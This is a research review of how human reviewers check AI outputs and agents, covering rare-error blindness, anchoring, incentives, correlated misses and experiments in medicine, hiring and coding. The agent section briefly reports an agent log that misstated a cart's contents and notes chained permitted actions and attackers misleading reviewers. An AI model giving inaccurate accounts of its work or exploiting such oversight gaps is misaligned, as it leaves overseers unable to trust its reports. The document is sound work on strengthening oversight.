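*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer "nothing there", but their ability to distinguish targets from other items did not reliably change. The size of this shift is less certain than its direction, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. Mind wandering may also contribute. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed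 due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared searches in which 10% or 50% of displays contained a target and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

A reviewer who becomes more willing to approve outputs rejects fewer correct ones but also catches fewer errors. In the standard model of such decisions, which assumes bell-shaped distributions of evidence, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors while rejecting 5% of correct outputs would catch about 33% if they rejected only 1% of correct outputs. With an AI error rate of 2%, 13 AI errors per 1,000 cases would get through instead of 8, but total errors, including wrongly rejected outputs, would fall from 57 to about 23. The change is sensible if all errors matter equally, but dangerous if the organisation relies on the reviewer to stop a rare disaster.

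Most of this research used images, shapes or letters. The effect also appeared in a simulated clerical job with 300 emails, where cyberattacks were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages than when they were more common. This task is closer to reading AI output, though spotting a malicious email is still simpler than finding a wrong assumption in a report.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Office reviewers seldom get such feedback, so laboratory studies may overstate the effect in ordinary review. In some tasks where people classify items one at a time without feedback, the effect reverses, and people widen their idea of a category as it becomes rare. A reviewer who did this would catch more borderline errors but also reject more correct outputs, a serious drawback when nearly all outputs are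 correct.

Each kind of error an AI makes can also be much rarer than its overall error rate suggests. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found items that appeared in more than 1% of searches 92% of the time, but found those that appeared in fewer than 0.15% only 27% of the time. An AI that is wrong in 2% of cases may make dozens of different mistakes, and a reviewer who is good at spotting wrong payment sums may never have seen a storm put in the wrong place.

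### Anchoring on an answer already seen

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number or answer already in view and adjust it too little. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Anchoring can therefore affect a reviewer who has no particular trust in the AI, whereas automation bias usually involves some deference to the machine.

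Estimating an unfamiliar percentage is quite unlike checking a fact that the reviewer can look up. It is more like reviewing a score, settlement or project timeline proposed by an AI, because no record contains the answer and the reviewer has to use judgement. In the commentary *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, Stein argues, without offering data, that fluent AI text can anchor judgement even when it is wrong, and that people without expertise treat good writing as a sign of good reasoning. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker, says that a professional tone and a plausible conclusion match the pattern experts expect, so they see no reason to look deeper.

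Tests give a code reviewer some protection, because a test can fail however convincing the code looks. But if the reviewer starts from the AI's interpretation of the task, they may write tests that check only that interpretation. Having the reviewer work out their own answer before seeing the AI's would avoid this, but it would mean doing much of the work twice.

### Time, volume and incentives

A reviewer who handles 500 cases in an eight-hour day without breaks has about 58 seconds for each. Better AI doesn't necessarily relieve this pressure, because it can also increase the number of cases. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency whose applications triple because AI makes them easier to prepare, while better screening halves the error rate. Harmful approvals then rise by half, for example from 20 among 500 applications to 30 among 1,500. With the same staff and hours,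 the time for each application falls to about 19 seconds.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long a sensible person would spend checking an AI's work. It assumes that finding an error takes an average of 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 minutes, and missing it causes 600 minutes of later work. Checking is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong in more than about 0.85% of cases. Above that point, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, from 4.3 minutes per case at an error rate of 2% to about 16 minutes at 20%. The checker catches 58% of errors at the lower rate and 96% at the higher one, so 0.85% of finished work contains an error in both cases. In this model, a more accurate AI reduces checking time but doesn't improve the finished work until it is accurate enough to use without checking.

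Reviewing 500 cases at 4.3 minutes each would take almost 36 hours. At 58 seconds each, Lijo's model predicts that a reviewer would catch about 17% of errors. These figures are illustrative and should not guide staffing, since Lijo chose the times for the example, tested the model only on AI reviewers, and left out false rejections. The model also shows how misplaced trust can waste time. A person who believes that the AI errs a tenth as often as it does can save about 12 minutes per task but cause a net loss of 33.5 minutes once someone deals with the extra errors. A manager who measures only the reviewer's speed would see an improvement despite the net loss.

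Paying reviewers for accuracy also becomes less effective as the AI improves. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, use the error formula above without false rejections, so effort changes the result only when the AI is wrong. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, checking improves 12% of answers when the AI's error rate is 20%, but only 1.2% when it is 2%. A bonus for each correct answer would have to be ten times larger to reward the same effort. Yin and colleagues prove that any payment rule based only on observed accuracy requires ever larger payments as AI errors approach zero. They propose a bonus for catching seeded errors instead, so the reward depends on how many errors the employer plants. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it, and seeding too many errors could have the same effect.

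### When two reviewers miss the same error

As with the two checks on a biometric match, how much a second reviewer helps depends on whether both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Two people who each miss 40% of errors jointly miss 16% only if their misses are independent, meaning that one person missing an error doesn't change the chance that the other will miss it too.

Two people can work separately and still fail this condition, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of the easy errors and 70% of the hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Each reviewer then misses 40% of errors overall. Together they miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% overall.

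In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026) showed 22 people the same displays twice and asked them to find the letter T among Ls. When a display contained two clear Ts, people missed the same letter both times as often as chance predicts (the square of the miss rate for a single viewing). When one T was clear and the other faint, they missed the same letter both times in 12.8% of displays, against 6.8% predicted by chance. The faint letter accounted for most of the excess. The experiment shows that some targets are persistently hard to see, but it compared each person only with themselves, so it doesn't measure how often two reviewers miss the same thing.

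Different AI checkers can also miss the same errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. Human reviewers may have the same difficulty when a summary leaves out a crucial fact, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

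Working as a pair can remove much of the independence that makes a second reviewer valuable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried to reduce the rare-target effect by having two people search together, but detection did not improve. A second reviewer who sees the first one's approval may also anchor on it.

The rule for combining two reviewers' opinions matters as much as their independence. In the 2% example, suppose the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If either reviewer can reverse the AI's answer, they miss only about 3 of the 20 errors but reverse about 96 correct answers, leaving about 99 errors in total. If both must reject an answer to reverse it, they miss about 13 errors but reverse only 2 or 3 correct answers, leaving about 15 errors, compared with 20 for the AI alone. An organisation mainly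 concerned about missed errors would still prefer to let either reviewer object, with a careful second look before anyone changes the answer.

### A benefits plan that depends on its reviewers

A plan's success can depend on the catch rate it assumes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates reviews of SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay part of the benefit costs. In the simulation's data, 26 states and the District of Columbia start at or above that threshold.

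In this plan, a language model checks each benefit decision after a caseworker makes it. The model compares the documents, the data entries and the calculation, and flags possible errors. An experienced reviewer examines each flag before payment. The main scenario assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect and that the reviewer corrects 80% of the real errors among the flags. Together they correct 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of detectable errors. If the reviewer corrects only 60% of the flagged errors, the share drops to 48%.

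Chohlas-Wood compares review of AI flags alone with a combined plan, in which a statistical risk score decides which flags reviewers check first and staff then search unflagged cases. The number of jurisdictions that get below 6% depends on the reviewers' correction rate:

| Share of real flagged errors corrected | AI flags alone | Combined plan |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 of 27 | 24 of 27 |
| 80% | 19 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
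| 100% | 21 of 27 | 27 of 27 |

The combined plan is more vulnerable to a reviewer who fails to correct a flagged error than to an AI that fails to flag one, because staff later search the unflagged cases and may find the error there. They do not search flagged cases again.

How much the combined plan saves depends heavily on how well staff find errors in ordinary searches, where they look without a flag. If these searches succeed 50% of the time, as the main scenario assumes, review based on risk scores alone typically costs about seven times as much as the combined plan. If they succeed 80% of the time, it costs 2.8 times as much, and both plans bring all 27 jurisdictions below the threshold. The combined plan is still cheaper in most places, so that conclusion is fairly robust.

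Chohlas-Wood did not measure any of these correction rates. The simulation also assumes that each check succeeds or fails independently, and it includes the time spent on false flags but not the chance that a reviewer will change a correct payment to a wrong one. Other assumptions matter even more when AI flags are used alone, with between 14 and 27 jurisdictions reaching the target depending on which types of error the AI can detect. Under the combined plan, if the reviewers' correction rate fell from 80% to 60%, two more jurisdictions would face a bill of at least 5% of their annual benefit spending.

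## Experiments on people checking AI recommendations

The SNAP simulation had to assume how many flagged errors a reviewer would correct. Experiments can measure how people respond to an AI's mistakes because the researchers know which answers are wrong. In the experiments discussed here, people caught between about 20% and 82% of the errors, depending on the reviewers and the type of error. They also rejected many correct answers, and in several cases the AI would have scored better on its own.

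### Two benchmarks for a reviewer

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students. Each person listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations to simulate a malfunction. The AI was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the heart sound on the screen also came from a different recording than the audio, as a further sign of malfunction.

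Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's recommendation before they classified the sound. The other half classified it first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. This second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which means making reviewers think before they see what the AI proposes. It also showed how well people classified the same recordings without help.

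With the AI's help, participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten. There were only two possible answers and the AI was wrong in all of the last ten cases, so participants caught 58% of its errors there. Unaided accuracy did not decline significantly, so harder recordings do not explain the fall. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% reported it. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

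Schlicker and colleagues propose two benchmarks for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, and at least as well as the person alone. In the first ten cases, participants classified 81% correctly with the AI's help, while the AI alone classified 90% correctly. In the other three sets, participants did better than the failing AI but worse than people working unaided. A hospital would therefore have got more correct classifications by using the AI alone while it worked and doctors alone once it failed.

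The first benchmark matters to an organisation that could run the AI without a reviewer, and the second to one that is deciding whether to give its staff an AI. The first is very easy to meet when the AI performs badly. In the last ten cases, for example, tossing a coin would have beaten the AI and nearly matched the doctors.

Judging first did not help. In the last ten cases, people who had done so were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer at the start. They had lost confidence in their unaided judgements during the session, although those judgements were no worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that these people doubted themselves more than they doubted the AI. The result may not hold for other tasks. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports an experiment with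 trainee teachers in which judging first did protect people.

All participants went through the four levels of reliability in the same order, so fatigue or practice could have affected the results. In the last ten cases, the AI was always wrong and the sound and pictures were mismatched, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. The participants also had no patient to examine and no other clinical information, such as vital signs. A doctor in a clinic has more ways to discover a wrong answer, but usually less time and more distractions.

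### The same benchmarks across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, had already made similar comparisons across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

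Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person gave worse results than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). They illustrate this with two tasks from Cabrera and colleagues. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

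This is a problem for human review, because organisations tend to adopt AI for tasks that it does well. The AI systems in the analysis are also old by now, and the less favourable case becomes more common as AI improves. But the researchers mostly measured average accuracy or quality, so the comparisons are weak evidence about a reviewer whose job is to stop one disastrous action a year.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and consider its conclusion too pessimistic. The typical experiment consisted of one session with about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right, so participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only ten of the 74 included conditions with feedback. With feedback, people and AI together did slightly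 better than the stronger of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), and without it they did slightly worse (*g* = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when people saw explanations of the AI's answers, with *g* = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

None of those experiments directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the results, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. Their objection is also weaker if office reviewers rarely find out whether they were right, because the experiments without feedback would then resemble office work more closely than those with it.

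### Mistakes in plain sight

Reviewers can fail to correct a mistake even when the right answer is in front of them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to reconsider a mark of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out a fair mark. For some teachers the fair mark was 8, so the 5 was too harsh, and for others it was 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers also randomised whether teachers were told that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI.

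If every teacher had kept the 5, the final marks would have been 3 points away from the fair one. In the harsh case, the average distance was 1.38 points when the mark was labelled as a colleague's and 1.58 when it was labelled as an AI's, about 14% more. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimate the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22% of the average distance under the human label. In the lenient case, the distances were 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI, which are not significantly different. That estimate is imprecise, so an effect as large as the one for harsh marks remains possible.

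The label mattered less than the presence of an existing mark. Whichever label teachers saw, about half of the original distance from the fair mark remained in the harsh case and more than 60% in the lenient one. Some teachers may have disagreed with the fair mark, for example because they wanted to reward effort. Still, the results look much like anchoring, and they would also be a poor outcome for a check on human colleagues.

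Teachers who thought the AI competent were more likely to let its harsh marks stand. They rated its competence after marking, so their ratings may partly justify what they had just done. The effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain. Each teacher marked only one exercise, so the experiment isolates the effect of the label but does not show how often teachers catch AI errors in everyday marking.

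Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured how often people caught an AI's errors. They had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. The original table was on the screen, so workers could look up each figure. Each worker checked ten figures. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

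The workers' accuracy varied with the type of error, even on a single page with the same instructions. They caught 82% of mistyped figures, such as those with two digits mixed up, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the written rules about which emissions count. One figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with two methods of accounting for electricity, and only 21% of workers accepted it.

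Beck and colleagues made the first three figures all correct for some workers and all wrong for others, to create a good or bad first impression of the AI. This made no meaningful difference to how the workers handled the other seven figures. They also offered half the workers a bonus of 0.75 pounds for being among the most accurate 10%, which made no meaningful difference either.

The third change did make workers object less often. Some workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the right one. Those with the extra step missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy was roughly the same. It was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, and the gap disappeared in the fuller statistical analysis. An organisation that worries mainly about missed errors should make it as easy to object as to approve.

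The task had only ten screens, which may be too few for boredom or fatigue to show. The experiment also had no group that extracted the figures without suggestions, so it is unclear how many of the missed errors people would have made by themselves.

### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

Discrimination is a harder error to review because each decision can look reasonable even when the whole set is unfair. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this kind of review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much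 of a loan to repay. Each professional's pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The others saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers explained this and warned that relying on the generic AI could lead to discrimination.

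Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals followed the generic AI and the fair one equally often, 55% of the time, which is little more than the 50% expected from choosing between two applicants at random. Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by always following either AI.

The AI's bias still affected the decisions, despite the low rate of agreement. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, only the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, they favoured men over women and Germans over Italians. A small but consistent influence over thousands of decisions was enough to change which group lost out. A manager would not have been able to tell this from the override rate of about 45%.

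The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, about equally with either AI and without one. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to overrule AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and giving decision-makers data on their own possible biases. Monitoring outcomes suits the problem better than reviewing individual decisions more carefully, because discrimination is easier to see as a pattern across many decisions.

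The stakes in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were a few euros, and the professionals knew only six things about each applicant and could only choose one of two. In a University of Washington experiment, described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, people picked three of five candidates to interview, and their choices largely reproduced the racial bias of a simulated AI. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which draws on a real recruitment platform, is more encouraging. Recruiters who searched the database themselves produced lists that were fairer to both genders than the AI's, and more deliberation made the lists fairer still. Unlike the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, these recruiters could look for candidates the AI had not suggested.

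### Experts who reject correct advice

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found trained people who lost accuracy by trusting an AI too little, whereas most worries about human review concern people who trust it too much. The study compared 47 professionally trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Everyone judged whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. Effective praise, for instance, names the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". Recommendations from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, were right 80% of the time.

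Chen and colleagues report that the tutors went wrong on 19.5% of the cases in which the AI was right, and the online participants on 13.1%. Those averages include a set of cases that people judged without seeing the AI's answer. Leaving that set out gives a clearer picture:

| | Tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
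| Correct advice rejected | 18% | 11% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 30% | 20% |

The tutors caught more of the AI's errors than the online participants did. But the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong, so the tutors lost more accuracy by rejecting correct recommendations than they gained from the extra catches. Both groups scored below the 80% that the AI scored alone. At that error rate, review reduces errors only if people reject wrong recommendations at more than four times the rate at which they reject correct ones. The tutors rejected wrong recommendations at only 1.7 times that rate, and the online participants at 1.9 times.

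These tutors can hardly be called experts. Their average age was 22, and without the AI they were no more accurate than people who lacked their training. The study is better evidence about trained people who have no advantage at the task than about experienced professionals.

More senior people also resist advice that would have helped them. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) recorded what clinicians did when their first diagnosis differed from the AI's. Professors of ear medicine switched to the AI's diagnosis in 66% of these cases, while doctors in specialist training did so in 80% to 84%. Across all ranks, the final diagnosis was right 96% of the time when clinicians switched and 32% of the time when they did not. Professors were right in 11 of the 26 cases in which they did not switch, somewhat better than the 32% average. The AI helped overall,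 since clinicians corrected 384 initial errors after seeing its advice and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was 75% accurate. Participants overruled it in 30.5% of cases, and about two-thirds of the advice they overruled was correct. Even if they had found the right answer every time they overruled wrong advice, their accuracy would have been about 64%. More detailed displays of the AI's advice made people accept more of it. Acceptance of correct advice rose from 68% to 77%, but the share of wrong advice that people overruled fell from 44% to 35%. As with the extra typing in Beck's experiment, people became more willing to approve advice without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

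*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues that found under-reliance to be more common than over-reliance. The comparison depends on whether one counts each error as a share of all cases or only of the cases where it could occur. Chen's tutors followed 70% of the wrong advice and rejected only 18% of the correct advice, which makes over-reliance look like the much bigger problem. But correct advice was four times as common, so under-reliance occurred in 14.5% of all cases and over-reliance in 13.9%. With the same two rates and a more accurate AI, under-reliance would be clearly more common overall, even though reviewers would still accept most wrong answers.

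### Why the results differ

#### Expertise

Experience seems to help most when it gives people their own way to find the right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI. When the suggestion was right, all groups rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly and very experienced ones 46%, which is still less than half.

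DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports a study in which medical training did little to help doctors spot an AI's errors. The AI had sorted patients with a fictitious disease into those who were highly sensitive to a treatment and those who were not. The treatment worked equally well in both groups, but doctors judged it more effective for the patients the AI had labelled sensitive. They made the same mistake when the treatment did nothing, much as lay people had in an earlier study. Because the disease was made up, the doctors could not check the AI's labels against prior knowledge of it and had to rely on the evidence they were shown.

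These results fit the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that people add most when they are better than the AI at the task. They also help explain why the same analysis found no significant difference between types of participant, since a job title is a poor measure of how well someone does the task unaided.

#### Stakes and incentives

The small bonus in Beck's experiment had no effect. Shimabukuro (2026), in a commentary written with the help of an AI, describes experiments in which incentives, combined with feedback on whether each answer was right, raised the share of faulty AI answers that people overruled from 20.0% to 42.3%. Beck's workers got no feedback, and only one in ten could win the bonus, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in the later experiments came from the money. Even with incentives and feedback, accuracy was 44 percentage points lower when the AI was faulty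 than when it was right.

No experiment of this kind puts a patient's life or the participant's career at risk. High stakes could make people check more carefully, or make them more afraid to overrule the AI. In the Joint Research Centre's interviews, professionals were more willing to accept an AI's help with trivial decisions. That suggests people are more cautious when a decision matters, but the evidence is self-reported.

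#### How visible the error is

In Beck's experiment, differences in visibility produced a gap of 82% to 31%, the widest within any single experiment. Real AI errors may be concentrated among the difficult cases, because cases that confuse an AI often confuse people too. When Chen's participants worked without the AI, they were wrong on just over half of the cases that the AI got wrong, but on only about a quarter of those it got right.

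People who make a mistake after seeing a wrong AI recommendation might have made it without the AI. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong. Some of that gap may arise because the cases the AI got wrong were harder. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared consultations in which doctors could see the AI's suggestion with consultations in which the AI ran in the background and they could not. When the AI was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 57% of consultations if they could see its suggestion and in 40% if they could not. The difference of about 17 points is the better estimate of the AI's influence, but it was based on only 98 consultations and was not statistically significant.

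Difficulty matters particularly to organisations that send people only the cases an AI is uncertain about, as Allianz does with pet insurance claims in Germany. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that an AI was uncertain about, 76 of which it had got wrong. Showing people the AI's two likeliest answers raised their accuracy on the questions the AI had got right but brought no meaningful gain on the others. People who saw the AI's wrong answers adopted them more than half the time. Showing reviewers the AI's answer to a case it is uncertain about can therefore waste much of the value of their review. The imbalance between questions the AI had got right and those it had got wrong did not appear when people instead answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answer.

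### What artificial error rates do to the findings

Researchers usually make the AI wrong much more often than a deployer would tolerate, and they may write the errors themselves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, counted 15 studies that used a real AI and seven that simulated one.

| Experiment | Share of AI answers that were wrong | Source of the errors | Catch rate |
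|---|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues | 10%, 40%, 50%, then 100% | Edited by researchers | 58% in the last ten cases |
| Beck and colleagues | 40% or 70%, by group (57% of the figures that counted) | Written by researchers, modelled on real AI errors | 31% to 82%, by type of error |
| Dratsch and colleagues, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 30%, after ten correct answers | Simulated | 20% to 46%, by experience |
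| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 25% | Model's own | 39% |
| Chen and colleagues | 20% | Model's own | 20% to 30%, by group |

Catch rates do not rise or fall consistently with error rates, because the tasks and the people also differ. But if people approve more readily when errors are rare, as research on rare targets suggests, laboratory results may overstate both how often reviewers catch mistakes and how often they object needlessly.

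Applying laboratory rates directly to office work can give absurd predictions. If Chen's tutors kept the same two rates with an AI that was wrong in 2% of cases, they would raise the error rate to about 19%, nearly all of it from rejecting correct answers. Real reviewers would probably object less often once they saw how rarely they were right, but the experiment cannot show how many errors they would still catch.

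Which kind of reviewer does best also depends on the AI's error rate. Among Beck's workers, 1,230 had completed a survey about their attitudes to AI at least a week before the task. Those who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors but rejected more correct figures, which made them more accurate overall because four of the seven figures were wrong. In Chen's experiment, only one answer in five was wrong, and the more trusting group did better. An employer who read only Beck's results might recruit sceptics to review an AI that is right 98% of the time, and end up with more mistakes than before. Sceptics could still be the right choice if a missed error does far more harm than a needless rejection.

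What people hear about an AI's accuracy can also affect how well they catch its errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants classified samples of dark and light cells, and the AI gave wrong advice on some samples in which the two were fairly evenly mixed. In the first phase, people who had heard that the AI was "20% wrong" misclassified 13% of these samples, compared with 20% for those who had heard that it was "80% correct", which means the same thing, and 29% for those who had heard nothing about its accuracy. Schlicker's participants had heard that their AI was 96% accurate, which was false from the first ten cases onwards. This claim may partly explain why they were slow to notice the decline, though a hospital could easily give its doctors an equally outdated figure.

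Researchers often also build up the AI's credibility. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, and participants in Chen's saw five. Beck's comparison of good and bad first impressions suggests that such a short run may not matter much. None of these experiments reproduced the situation of a claims officer, who may see several hundred correct summaries before the first mistake.

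Among the experiments in the table, only Schlicker's and Beck's changed how often the AI was wrong. Beck's varied only the first three of its ten figures, so that either four or seven of the ten were wrong. Schlicker's used a fixed order and kept the AI's error rate at 10% or higher. Sessions this short would reveal little at a realistic error rate. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, a 40-case session contains fewer than one error on average, and about 45% of sessions contain none.

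## Experiments on people supervising AI agents

In the experiments described so far, people checked one answer at a time, such as a diagnosis or a figure from a table. An AI agent may take dozens of actions before it delivers a result, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who had an agent order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries online. The participant read and believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two.

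The person checking an agent did not do the work and may not know what choices the agent made. They usually see a log or summary that the AI also wrote, which can be wrong too. The result may look fine until someone runs the one test that exposes the error. Actions that are harmless separately can do harm together, a problem that *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses. For example, an agent might have permission to read customer files and to send emails, but not to email a customer file to a stranger. An attacker can also try to mislead the reviewer.

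People can supervise an agent at several points. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. Most of the experiments below test only the review of finished work.

### Silent defects in a coding agent's work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote its code directly into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before handing in each task, they had to pass automatic checks with hidden contents. The researchers had told them the checks covered only basic functionality.

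Each person had six tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. In the last two, it visibly failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

Participants readily spotted the visible failures, but a catch rate for these would mean little because the software flagged the fault and nobody could submit code that failed the checks. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first three tasks, average confidence was 4.3 after a fix and 4.1 after a miss. In the last three, it was 4.2 after a fix and 3.9 after a miss.

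One task was to add up the charges on each member's account. The code had to count approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's code treated refunds as cancellations, so it ignored them too. A reasonable test with an approved charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $30 would miss the mistake, because the faulty code gives the correct total of $50. Testing an approved charge of $50 with a refund of $50 would expose it, since the total should be zero but the code still gives $50. Someone could also find the mistake by reading the code carefully, without running it.

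Nine of 12 participants fixed this defect, the highest rate for any task. Only one of 12 fixed the defect in a task meant to merge overlapping classes in the same room, where the code also merged back-to-back classes, such as one from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11. A single short test would also have exposed this mistake, but participants had to think of testing back-to-back classes. Average confidence was 4.5 on the billing task and 4.1 on the class task, a small difference given the gap in catch rates.

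### Feeling careful and finding the defect

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three things that people easily confuse. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully someone believes they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as running the code or rereading the requirements. Oversight is effective only if they find and fix the defect. The researchers traced how far each of the 71 reviews got:

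| How the review ended | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Participant did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Participant tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
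| Participant fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than the instructions required, so a manager watching them would have seen them reviewing the code. Most failures happened because participants never produced evidence of the defect. Some asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In four tasks, participants recognised the defect but could not repair it. In an ordinary workplace, they could still have rejected the code, and counting these tasks as catches would raise the catch rate to 45%.

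Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide than their confidence to whether they had fixed the defect. The thoroughness ratings averaged 4.1 out of 5 when participants fixed the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. But people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others, so an organisation could not use these ratings to pick its best reviewers.

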